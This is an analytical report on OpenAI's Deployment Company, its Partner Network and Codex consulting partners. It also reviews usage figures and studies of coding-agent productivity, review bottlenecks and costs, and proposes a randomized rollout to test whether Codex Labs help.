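On 11 May 2026, twenty days after launching Codex Labs, OpenAI opened the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, which sends forward deployed engineers into customers' organisations to build AI systems. DeployCo does some of the same work as OpenAI's consulting partners. In June, OpenAI announced the OpenAI Partner Network, a programme for outside firms that sell and install its products. Both cover much more than Codex. A customer that needs more help after a Codex Lab could go to DeployCo or to a firm in the network, and OpenAI has a financial interest in which one gets the work.

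### Who owns the Deployment Company

OpenAI owns most of DeployCo and controls it. The company started with more than $4 billion of investment, which it can use to expand and buy other firms. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reports that investors valued the business at $10 billion before their investment.

OpenAI said it had 19 partners in the venture but named only 15. The private-equity firm TPG leads the group, followed by Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield. Goldman Sachs, SoftBank and the Spanish bank BBVA are also partners. Three of the investors are consultancies: Capgemini, McKinsey, and Bain & Company, which is a separate firm from Bain Capital. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture* adds that OpenAI was reportedly investing $500 million of its own, with an option to add up to $1.5 billion, and would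 hold shares with extra votes.

The partners can supply customers as well as money, since they sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* calls the private-equity firms' holdings a captive distribution channel. A firm that owns a chain of dental clinics, for example, can suggest that they hire DeployCo. The firm then stands to gain from the fee as well as from any improvement in the clinics, so its suggestion isn't neutral advice.

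### What the guaranteed return means

Axios confirmed that DeployCo's investors get a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and that their profits are capped. OpenAI left both terms out of its announcement. Axios didn't say what period the 17.5% covers, but the Financial Times, as cited by The Decoder, reported that the private-equity investors get it every year. The Next Web says the guarantee lasts five years.

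A 17.5% return on $4 billion would be $700 million if earned once, but $3.5 billion if earned every year for five years, or nearly $5 billion if compounded.

It isn't clear who has to pay if DeployCo falls short of the minimum return. If OpenAI does, the arrangement resembles an expensive loan, except that investors can earn more than the minimum, up to the cap. It would be hard to cover the minimum from consulting fees alone, since with 500 engineers DeployCo would need an annual profit of $1.4 million per engineer to make $700 million a year. Investors could also get their return by selling their shares at a higher price, if buyers thought the business was worth that much. OpenAI probably expects much of the benefit to come from customers who keep paying for its models after the engineers have left.

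The guarantee also makes the investment weaker evidence that DeployCo will succeed, because investors with a guaranteed return mainly need to believe that the guarantor can pay. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* presents the size of the investment as a sign that the economics work. Capgemini, McKinsey and Bain & Company may have different terms, because the Financial Times described the annual guarantee only for private-equity investors.

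### From diagnosis to a working system

DeployCo typically starts a project by identifying where AI could be most valuable. The customer's managers and staff then help choose a few processes to work on, and DeployCo's engineers design, build and test the systems inside the organisation. They also connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls.

Suppose a freight company hires DeployCo. DeployCo's engineers find 30 possible uses for AI, and the company chooses customs declarations. Clerks spend 20 minutes on each one, including 12 looking for the right tariff code, which determines the tax on the goods. The engineers build an agent that reads the invoice, suggests a code and fills in the form.

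The engineers test the agent on 2,000 old declarations whose correct codes are known, and it gets 88% right. Most mistakes involve goods made of several materials, such as a bag that is part leather and part nylon, so the engineers send declarations for such goods to a clerk. The agent prepares the rest, and clerks approve them before they go to customs. The company tries this at one port before using it everywhere.

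BBVA worked on a project of this kind with OpenAI's in-house engineers. Zhao (赵) reports in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, that the bank had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk before an OpenAI engineer suggested a different design, in which some agents check the work of others. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. With one answer in five still wrong, someone at the bank presumably has to check the results. BBVA is also a DeployCo partner, which gives it a reason to speak well of the work.

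Colin Jarvis, who leads OpenAI's in-house forward deployed engineers, told the Journal that they work in teams of one to five and stay for months or years. At the end of July, DeployCo was still choosing its first customers and planned to prioritize companies that had long worked with OpenAI. A business that first contacted OpenAI that summer was therefore more likely to get a Codex Lab or a consultancy than help from DeployCo.

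### Tomoro, Northslope and Anthropic's rival company

DeployCo got its first engineers by buying other firms and borrowing some of OpenAI's staff. When DeployCo launched, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a London consultancy founded in 2023. Tomoro had about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Its clients included Tesco, the games company Supercell, and Virgin Atlantic, which OpenAI had named in April, among others, as a Codex user.

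The second firm, Northslope, was founded by people from Palantir, a data-software company that has long placed its engineers with customers. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* reports that the deal would give DeployCo hundreds of forward deployed engineers. OpenAI didn't disclose the price of either firm. Both deals needed regulatory approval, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced that either has closed.

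Anthropic launched a similar effort a week before OpenAI, according to *IBM partners with OpenAI to drive enterprise AI deployment* (Greiner, 2026). *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (Parekh, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, describes Anthropic's services company, Ode, as a $1.5 billion venture with the private-equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Ode has about 160 senior engineers, some of whom it hired by buying the startup Fractional AI in May. DeployCo has nearly three times as much money and probably more engineers. Goldman Sachs has invested in both companies.

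In May, The Next Web wrote that OpenAI relied on its own experts while Anthropic relied on outside partners. By August, each company had both a services business and a partner network, so that difference had mostly disappeared.

### How the Partner Network ranks firms

OpenAI (2026) announced the Partner Network on 14 June with a group of large firms. The trade publication Channel Dive lists Accenture, PwC, McKinsey, BCG and Bain & Company as partners, as well as the much smaller Eliza, which had run public Codex workshops. The network opened to other firms on 15 July, as CRN's *OpenAI’s Inaugural Partner Network Is Officially Live; What Partners Need To Know* reported.

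To apply, a firm tells OpenAI about its capabilities, technical skills and experience with customers. Its staff then take OpenAI's training, and the firm can start selling alongside OpenAI's sales teams.

The network has three tiers: Select, Advanced and Elite. In CRN's *OpenAI Unveils Partner Program, $150M Investment; Channel Chief Sees ‘Massive Opportunity’ Ahead*, Colleen Kapase says that a firm must first earn a specialisation, a recognition of expertise in one area. OpenAI then looks at how many sales opportunities the firm is pursuing with it and how many customer projects the firm has delivered.

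These criteria reward activity more than results. Suppose two firms each deliver 20 projects, and a year later the first firm's clients still use 18 of the systems while the second's use six. If OpenAI counts only projects, the firms score the same. Kapase said OpenAI would probably use customer satisfaction data eventually, which would help clients more than the number of joint sales does.

Codex is one of the specialisations, along with cybersecurity, agents and OpenAI's API, the service that lets other programs use its models. A Codex specialisation is meant to show customers that a firm has proven skill with Codex. For a client that wants help with software, it should be more useful than a tier, since a firm could presumably reach a high tier through cybersecurity work. Kapase told Haranas that in November OpenAI added 18 "competencies", four for types of product and the rest for particular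 industries.

OpenAI started the network with a $150 million fund. Kapase said the money would pay for training, marketing and part of project costs. By November, about 2,500 firms had joined, so the fund averaged $60,000 per firm. It was also paying for hackathons and proof-of-concept trials by then, and OpenAI planned to add more money in 2027. DeployCo's starting investment was about 27 times as large as the fund.

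For a small consultancy, though, $60,000 could determine whether a trial goes ahead. If a trial costs $80,000 and the fund pays half, the client gets a cheaper trial, but the consultancy has a reason to propose OpenAI's products even if a rival's would suit the client better.

### The Forward Deployed Experts pilot

OpenAI is also training some partners' staff to work more like its own forward deployed engineers. Its Forward Deployed Experts pilot takes place at OpenAI's headquarters, and participants have to pass case studies based on real customers' problems. Kapase wants them to act "as an extension of our team".

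Kapase said the pilot's training would be part of the requirement for Elite status, but CRN's *OpenAI’s New Partner Network* says only Elite partners can take part. These can't both be strictly true for a new firm, which would need the training to become Elite and Elite status to get the training. Perhaps OpenAI lets firms that are close to Elite take part.

In November, Eliza's engineers attended what its chief executive, Stephen Garden, called a forward-deployed engineering boot camp at OpenAI. He said Eliza had signed about 50 clients in 2026 and was working with OpenAI on another 100.

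### The tiers of the Codex partners

Some of the seven Codex partners rank higher than others. In the summer, OpenAI's *Tata Consultancy Services (TCS)* listed TCS as an Elite partner. OpenAI's *Accenture Federal Services* gives the same tier to the part of Accenture that works for the US government, but this doesn't establish the global firm's tier. PwC, Infosys and CGI were Advanced partners.

TCS had a higher tier than PwC, even though TCS issued no press release about Codex in April and PwC had a long list of projects with OpenAI. The criteria could explain this, because public announcements don't count towards promotion and a firm may be selling and delivering many projects without announcing them.

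The awards from OpenAI's partner summit don't help much in choosing between the firms, because at least six of the seven won one. TCS won for modernising applications and Infosys for modernising software at scale, which sound nearly the same. Cognizant's award was the only one of the six with Codex in its name.

Smaller firms can join too. In October, OpenAI made Enlighten Designs, a software company from Hamilton, New Zealand, a Select partner (Sugue, 2026, *Enlighten Designs named OpenAI Select Partner in NZ*). A local council there may find it easier to hire Enlighten, which already works with local government, than to get the attention of TCS.

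IBM joined in August. It will add Codex and ChatGPT to IBM Consulting Advantage, the platform its consultants use, and create an OpenAI practice. It also plans to certify thousands of consultants and engineers through the network. The work covers helping clients use AI in their daily business, cybersecurity, and modernising old applications. IBM should be well placed to modernise applications, since it makes the mainframes on which many old COBOL programs run.

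The agreement gave OpenAI another large partner but offered customers nothing very unusual. Mark Tauschek of Info-Tech Research Group told Greiner that such agreements were becoming "table stakes", the minimum a firm needs to compete. He expected companies to choose a consultancy that works with the AI supplier they already prefer.

### Did OpenAI certify 300,000 consultants?

In June, OpenAI said it aimed to "train and enable 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026". With 200 days left in the year, it needed to certify about 1,500 a day.

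By mid-November, OpenAI was reporting its progress in badges, and one person can earn several. *OpenAI Partner Network Hits 2,500 Partners And 300K Badges* (Haranas, 2026) put the total at about 300,000 on 18 November, when Kapase said OpenAI would "blow through" its goal that month. If no badges were earned before the June announcement, that total works out to about 1,900 a day. Haranas also describes the original goal as 300,000 badges, but in June Kapase told CRN that OpenAI wanted "to certify 300,000 individuals".

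The number of people certified could be much lower than the number of badges. In October, more than 21,000 Cognizant employees held over 40,000 badges, or about 1.9 each. If other firms had the same ratio, 300,000 badges would belong to roughly 158,000 people, a little over half the original goal. To reach 300,000 people by the end of December, OpenAI would have to certify about 3,300 more every day. The ratio could be lower elsewhere, especially at firms that started training later, but the number of badges alone isn't enough to establish that OpenAI has met its original goal.

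The value of a badge also depends on what people must do to earn it. There are about 15 types, some for sales and others for technical subjects such as building agents. Haranas says earning one takes rigorous training, but doesn't describe the tests or say how many people fail. A client therefore can't assume that someone with an OpenAI badge knows how to program. The case studies in the Forward Deployed Experts pilot sound like a better test, but far fewer people take them.

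Badges can also go out of date quickly. Kapase said in June that OpenAI was releasing major models every six weeks, so consultants couldn't certify in January and rely on that knowledge for the rest of the year. A client could ask when a consultant earned a badge and what they have built since.

### Is OpenAI competing with its partners?

DeployCo and the consultancies make similar promises, so a bank with a stalled pilot could reasonably hire either. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said at DeployCo's launch that customers needed help "going from pilot to production". When CGI announced its Advanced status, Russell Goodenough, its head of AI for the UK and Australia, said most organisations needed a partner who could produce measurable value, not another pilot.

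Axios suggested that a cynic would say OpenAI had persuaded Capgemini, McKinsey and Bain & Company to help fund "their own disintermediation", meaning their removal as intermediaries between OpenAI and its customers. Its more generous explanation was that the three firms would learn more about OpenAI's technology and plans, knowledge they could pass on to clients.

The closest thing to a reply from OpenAI is in the partner network's launch announcement: "No single company can deliver every solution, in every market, for every customer." OpenAI also said DeployCo would work alongside the consultancies in the Frontier Alliances. It had already said in April that it couldn't meet demand for Codex, so its position seems to be that there is enough work for everyone. Kapase's remark in *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners* (Haranas, 2026) that "there's room for both" referred to large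 and small partners, not to partners and DeployCo.

The numbers mostly support this for now. If DeployCo had 400 engineers in teams of four, it could serve 100 customers at once. Cognizant's OpenAI group alone has more than 25,000 people. The Next Web cites unnamed analysts who expect DeployCo to have 2,000 to 4,000 engineers within three years. Even 4,000 would be less than a sixth of Cognizant's group.

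Even as a small competitor, DeployCo can take the best work by choosing customers with large budgets and new kinds of problems, leaving the consultancies with training and maintenance. It also wants to find solutions that work for many customers. If its engineers turned the freight company's customs agent into a standard product, the next 50 freight companies might need much less help from anyone.

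The partners have said little about this risk in public. Capgemini says DeployCo is meant to "enable, train, and partner with" firms like itself. Its strategy chief expects the investment to help Capgemini win "a greater share of the growing market" for AI projects. OpenAI's *McKinsey & Company* describes McKinsey's work as coordinated with OpenAI's forward deployed engineers. Accenture, PwC, BCG and Bain & Company all praised the Partner Network in statements to CRN, but none of the published comments mentioned competition from DeployCo.

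If DeployCo takes clients from the three consultancies, their investment may offset some of the loss, but probably not much. Suppose a consultancy invested $50 million and received 17.5% a year, or $8.75 million. If it normally makes a 10% profit on its work, losing $87.5 million of annual revenue to DeployCo would cancel out that return. For a large consultancy, that could be a few contracts. Early knowledge of OpenAI's plans may well be worth more to it than the return.

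Kapase welcomed smaller AI specialists, with 100 to 150 people, to the network, and Tomoro was about that size when OpenAI agreed to buy it. The Next Web described Tomoro as effectively OpenAI's unofficial deployment arm in Europe. A successful small partner might therefore hope that DeployCo will buy it next, while its competitors might worry about losing a client to a firm that OpenAI now owns.

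Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner thinks the large consultancies still have an advantage. According to Zhao, he told the Journal that AI companies lack the access to boards and senior executives they need to discuss how a whole business should change. OpenAI replied that it often talks to boards about AI strategy. In November, Kapase said OpenAI was working with partners to reach chief executives and boards, which suggests that OpenAI still finds the consultancies' contacts useful.

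What happens to individual customers would be the best evidence of whether DeployCo and the consultancies help each other or compete. If DeployCo builds a company's first system and a consultancy then extends it to 20 offices, they are helping each other. If DeployCo also wins the later work, or OpenAI's sales staff send most of the large projects to DeployCo, the consultancies are right to worry. OpenAI could reassure them by publishing its rules for dividing customers, including what happens when a partner finds the customer first. The consultancies could report their revenue from OpenAI projects separately from their other AI revenue, and show how much of it came from OpenAI referrals.

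### How a request could pass between them

Suppose a supermarket chain with 600 developers asks OpenAI for help with Codex. OpenAI might start with a Codex Lab, in which two teams learn to use Codex for tests and code review. If the chain's champions can teach the other teams, the chain may not need more outside help.

The chain then decides to replace its 30-year-old stock system, which would take 40 people two years. That project is a poor fit for a DeployCo team of five, so OpenAI might recommend a Codex partner, or the chain could find one in OpenAI's partner directory. Later, the chain wants agents to decide how much fresh food each shop should order, which affects buying, deliveries and staffing. The chain has no existing system to copy, so this project might suit DeployCo, and a consultancy could train the shop managers afterwards.

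But a consultancy could probably build the ordering agents too. The supermarket should request proposals from both and ask each who will maintain the system after the first team leaves.

| | Purpose | Staff | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Labs | Teach a customer's teams to use Codex on their own work | OpenAI specialists, possibly with certified partners | Workshops and working sessions; no standard length published |
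| Codex partners | Deploy Codex for clients, including on large modernisation projects | Engineers and consultants from the seven firms | Depends on the project; length of the agreements with OpenAI not disclosed |
| Deployment Company | Build AI systems inside a customer's organisation | Hundreds of forward deployed engineers; OpenAI's in-house teams have one to five | Probably months to years, like the in-house projects |
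| Partner Network | Train, rank and fund firms that sell and install OpenAI's products | Employees of about 2,500 partner firms | Continuing membership; projects vary |

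## What is known about results

A company asking whether Codex works could mean whether people use it, whether it speeds up tasks, whether the company delivers more or better software, or whether the gain is worth the cost. The answers can differ. If developers write code twice as fast but it then waits three weeks for review, the company may release no more software than before.

OpenAI's own figures are mostly about use. Outside researchers have studied speed and delivery, though usually for coding agents in general.

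### How many people use Codex

OpenAI reported these weekly active users during 2026, meaning people who used the product at least once in a week:

| Date | Weekly users | Products counted |
|---|---:|---|
| Early March | 1.6 million | Codex |
| Later in March | 2 million | Codex |
| Early April | 3 million | Codex |
| 21 April | 4 million | Codex |
| 2 June | 5 million | Codex |
| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
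| Late August | about 20 million | Probably both |
| 29 September | more than 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The early March figure comes from Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026). OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that by June about 20% of users were knowledge workers, not developers. That would be roughly a million people.

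The later figures aren't comparable with these. On 9 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for research, documents and other office tasks. 董 reported in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that OpenAI also merged the separate Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app. From then on, OpenAI gave one user count for both agents, in which someone who asks ChatGPT Work to summarise a contract once a week counts the same as a developer who runs Codex all day.

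A Chinese analysis, 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said what counted as an active user, or how many of them were existing ChatGPT users trying an agent for the first time. OpenAI also reset everyone's usage limits at several milestones and temporarily lifted the five-hour limits on its Plus, Business and Pro plans.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) noted that the July total counted weekly users, not paying seats. The August figure is less clear. According to 虎嗅's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), the head of Codex said that Codex had passed 20 million users, but internal data obtained by CNBC gave about the same number for OpenAI's coding and work agents together. It seems more likely that the figure covers both kinds of agents.

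The latest count, from IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), is a little under 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

This growth cannot confidently be credited to Codex Labs. Codex already had four million users when the programme launched. It had added the most recent million in about two weeks, while the next million took about six weeks. The large increase in July coincided with a new model, a new product and looser limits. Codex Labs and the consultancies also work with one company at a time, so even a very successful programme might barely change the global user count.

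### How companies and OpenAI's own staff use it

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of Codex use. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. They compared people on personal plans, people on business plans and OpenAI's own staff. They used software to classify requests so that no researcher had to read them.

In the four weeks before 11 June, 17.3% of active users on business plans used Codex at least once, compared with fewer than 1% on personal plans. Codex accounted for 63.3% of business users' output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT, and 99.8% of those of OpenAI's staff.

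Token shares can make adoption look broader than it is. Engineers on business plans generated an average of 26.8% of their own output tokens with Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of the group's total. For example, if seven engineers use only ChatGPT and generate 1,000 tokens each, while three use only Codex and generate 20,000 each, Codex's average share per engineer is 30%, but its share of the total is about 90%. A company could have a large Codex bill even if many of its engineers never use it.

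During the week that Johnston and colleagues examined, about two-thirds of business users never had two tasks running at the same time. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users never did, and nearly 29% had at least five agents running at some point.

The researchers also used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request. Their sample was 0.1% of personal accounts whose users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The share of users who made at least one request estimated to need more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

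OpenAI's summary, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), describes these estimates as "directional rather than exact". The share can also rise just because people use Codex more. If 1% of all requests are that large, someone who makes 10 requests a month has about a 10% chance of making at least one large request, and someone who makes 30 has a 26% chance. The figures cover what people asked Codex to do, whether or not it succeeded.

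Between November 2025 and June 2026, the monthly output tokens of OpenAI's median employee in a legal role rose 13-fold, and those of its median researcher rose more than 50-fold. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. These figures measure effort, not results. For example, a lawyer who asks for six drafts of a contract instead of one generates more tokens but still ends up with one contract.

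OpenAI's report on knowledge work, released on 2 June, found that non-developers mainly used Codex to make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. Their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. In *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026), Constellation Research thought OpenAI had published the report to win back attention from Anthropic, but agreed that the audience was broadening. OpenAI later said that the number of non-developers on business plans had grown 189-fold since August 2025. It gave no starting number, so the increase could be from a handful of people per company.

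The June study didn't measure productivity, quality or cost, and this is its more serious limitation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, also objected that every number in it came from the company that sells Codex. That warning is fair, but only OpenAI can count its users, and the study includes a clear account of how it did so.

### What customers have reported

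OpenAI's customer examples from April mostly name a task without giving the result. OpenAI gave no before-and-after figures for Virgin Atlantic's test coverage or "team velocity", and didn't say how much time Codex saved Cisco.

Useless or harmful tests can also raise coverage, as they did in the bank example, so a coverage figure alone would not be enough to judge Virgin Atlantic's result. An outsider would also want to know how many bugs reached passengers before and after.

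Accenture compares two lengths of time, "hours, not weeks", but doesn't name a project. In OpenAI's partner network announcement, the chief executive of the laboratory-equipment company Agilent says that OpenAI and BCG are speeding up Agilent's use of AI, but gives no figure.

OpenAI has been more specific about its own results. Besides the fivefold rise in contracts that its finance team processed, it claimed that Codex had increased its engineers' pull requests by 70%, LatestLY reported. Pull requests vary a lot in size, so engineers can raise the count by splitting the same work into more of them.

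Epoch AI, a research group, studied 7,524 pull requests merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. It used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each one. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor merged work that the models estimated would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours, or three normal working days.

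This is better evidence than a count of pull requests, because someone had to accept each change. But large changes aren't always useful. People who build Codex are also presumably unusually good at using it, so an insurer's developers working on 30-year-old code may do much worse.

### Whether coding agents make developers faster

The best-known experiment on this subject is now mainly of historical interest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers in early 2025. It had them list 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers had believed that AI was making them about 20% faster.

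METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including Claude Code and Codex. It included 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

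Both intervals include zero change, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

One developer told METR they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Leaving out such a task removes a 90% time saving from the results. Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

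A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), put the average speedup in the sample at 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the context. For a company deciding where to start with Codex, the average is less useful than knowing which of its tasks are near the top of that range.

Self-reported gains are much larger. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial.

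So the experiment probably understates the effect and the survey probably overstates it. Both covered tools that OpenAI and its rivals have since improved. A developer using late-2026 models could reasonably expect a larger gain than METR measured in 2025, but METR's figures don't show how much larger.

### Why more code doesn't mean as much more software

Developers can get faster without their company getting much faster. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They combined public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools, including Codex, Claude and GitHub Copilot.

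The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a developer from the same week a year earlier who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks. They chose the earlier year because a developer who seems not to use AI today may be using it privately. They also ran the same analysis on ordinary programming tools to check that it didn't find effects where there shouldn't be any.

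With autocomplete and both kinds of agent, those that work alongside the developer and those that work alone, activity rose by these amounts:

| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards software that users can install. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means one is a poor replacement for the other.

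A simplified version of their model shows how strong this limit is. Let $C$ be the amount of code and $R$ the amount of human review, both starting at 1. If the two matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a final output of

$$Y = (0.5C^{-3} + 0.5R^{-3})^{-1/3}$$

Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and adding even more code does not raise it further. The equal weights are invented, and the real model has several stages, but the lesson is similar. After the first gain from extra code, a company benefits more from speeding up review than from generating more code.

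The study covers public projects, not the internal software that most Codex partners work on. A large company usually has more approvals than an open-source project, so the later stages could hold it back even more. It also has more people to run those stages, and a consultancy could help it redesign the stages. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises companies to look at where people spend too much time and ask whether AI can help there.

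More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software either. The researchers found more new apps overall across four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months.

### Review, defects and maintenance

Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, found a similar bottleneck inside companies. In its data on more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91%. Standard measures of software delivery didn't change. Teams that use AI heavily may also differ from other teams in other ways, so AI may not explain the whole increase in review time.

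Defects and maintenance problems are harder to study because they can appear after a trial has ended. Some developers in METR's study said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests and documents they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

A hypothetical example shows how extra review and bug fixing can reduce the time Codex saves. A team of 20 developers makes 100 changes a month, and each change takes six hours to write and one hour to review. Suppose Codex halves the writing time, but review time rises by 91%, as in the Faros data, and the team gets three extra bugs a month that take 25 hours each to fix.

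| Hours per month | Without Codex | With Codex |
|---|---:|---:|
| Writing | 600 | 300 |
| Review | 100 | 191 |
| Extra bugs | 0 | 75 |
| Total | 700 | 566 |

The developers write code twice as fast, but the team saves only 19% of its hours, or 134 hours a month. At $60 an hour, that time is worth about $8,000. Codex would cost $3,000 a month at $150 per developer, leaving the team about $5,000 ahead. With seven extra bugs instead of three, the team would save only 34 hours and would lose about $1,000 a month after paying for Codex.

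Even this leaves out the cost of maintaining the code for the next ten years and assumes that the team has something useful to do with the hours it saves. Uber's chief operating officer raised this sort of difficulty when he said he couldn't yet connect Claude Code use with more useful features for customers.

### GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot agent

Some modernisation projects have clearer results, because a new program replaces an old one on a specific date. In 2026 GitHub used the programming language Rust to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, in the newsletter Engineer's Codex (2026), reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work with AI agents.

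The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the same job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. If a team of six costs $1.2 million a year, the job would have cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million. The AI bill is about 5 to 10 percent of that, but it leaves out the pay of the engineer and the supporting team, so the whole project cost more.

GitHub couldn't run the project twice, so the saving depends on the engineer's estimate of how long it would have taken without AI. Even if that estimate is double the true figure, finishing in three and a half months is impressive. GitHub sells coding agents, so it has an obvious reason to publicise the result.

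A bank rewriting an old COBOL system probably won't move as fast, because GitHub's software was recent and the people who understood it were still around. The bank may have to work out its payment rules from the code, as the electricity company in the earlier example did with its late fees. But the GitHub case shows that a large rewrite no longer has to take years, and a client could use it to question a consultancy's two-year schedule.

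### What the evidence says about Codex Labs and the consultancies

None of these studies compares companies that had a Codex Lab with similar companies that didn't, or a consultancy's Codex projects with projects that clients ran themselves. They can suggest what kind of help would be useful, but they don't show whether OpenAI and its partners provide it.

OpenAI's usage study gives some support to its argument that the main obstacle is now organisations, not models, because people with access to the same models use them very differently depending on where they work. But OpenAI also employs far more AI experts than a typical company, and its staff have no usage limits.

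The closest thing to a test of training is perhaps the use of Codex by OpenAI's own lawyers and recruiters. They barely used it in January 2026, but by early April it produced about 20% of their output tokens, and within another month about 75%. During this period OpenAI ran training sessions and regularly collected feedback, which seems much like what a Lab offers. But the desktop app launched in February and better models arrived in the same months, and Johnston and colleagues didn't try to separate the effects of the training, the app and the models.

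The GitHub study suggests a Lab that only teaches developers to write better requests would have a limited effect on releases. Helping reviewers handle more code might have a larger effect. OpenAI offers to help customers redesign their workflows, but the time a Lab spends on this probably depends on the customer.

Comparing customers before and after a Lab wouldn't show whether the Lab made a difference, because a company that had one in early July would have used OpenAI's agents more that month anyway.

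Companies that ask for a Lab also differ from those that don't, so comparing them with all other Codex customers could make the programme look better or worse than it is. Some may have an enthusiastic head of engineering, a generous budget and good automated tests, and would have done well with Codex anyway. Others may ask because their first attempt failed, and could have worse results than average even if the Lab helped.

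### How a staggered rollout could measure the difference

OpenAI said in April that it couldn't meet demand, so some companies presumably had to wait for help. If OpenAI chose at random which companies to help first, it could fairly test whether the help works by comparing those companies with the ones still waiting.

Suppose 300 companies that already have Codex ask for a Lab. OpenAI groups them by size and current use, then draws lots within each group so that 100 companies get a Lab in January, 100 in April and 100 in July. All 300 have access to the same models throughout, so a new release affects all of them.

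Before January, the average company makes four software releases a month. By the end of March, the average is 5.2 at companies that have had a Lab and 4.8 at those still waiting, so the Lab added 0.4 releases a month. A before-and-after comparison of the Lab companies alone would give 1.2, because it would include the 0.8 that would have happened anyway.

If the change in releases varies between companies with a standard deviation of one, the margin of error with 300 companies is about 0.24 either way, so an effect of 0.4 is fairly clear. With only 60 companies, the margin is 0.54, and the same result could easily be chance. OpenAI wants to bring Codex to thousands of engineering organisations, so it should be able to find 300.

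OpenAI would have to include companies that cancelled their Lab or stopped using Codex in the results. If 15 of the first hundred gave up because their developers disliked Codex, results from only the remaining 85 would make the programme look better than it was. METR ran into a related problem when developers withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without AI.

Releases shouldn't be the only measure, because a company can split one release into two. The companies could also record:

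- the time from starting a task to putting the change into use;
- hours spent on review;
- bugs found in the following 90 days, and changes the team had to undo;
- the full cost, including employees' time in the sessions;
- how many developers still use Codex six months later.

The last of these requires some companies to wait longer, because by July every company in this example has had a Lab. Someone other than OpenAI should agree on the main measure before the first Lab and analyse the results afterwards.

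A single large company could run a smaller version with its own teams. It should probably choose whole departments at random instead of teams, because a champion from a team that had a Lab might teach nearby teams, which would make the Lab's effect look smaller than it is.

Consultancies are harder to test because their projects differ so much, but some clients have many similar jobs. An insurer with 200 small programs to update to a newer version of Java could randomly assign 100 to a consultancy using Codex and the rest to its own developers, also using Codex. If the consultancy finished sooner with no more bugs, the insurer could compare the time saved with the fee. A third group, updated by the consultancy without Codex, would show how much of the gain came from the tool.

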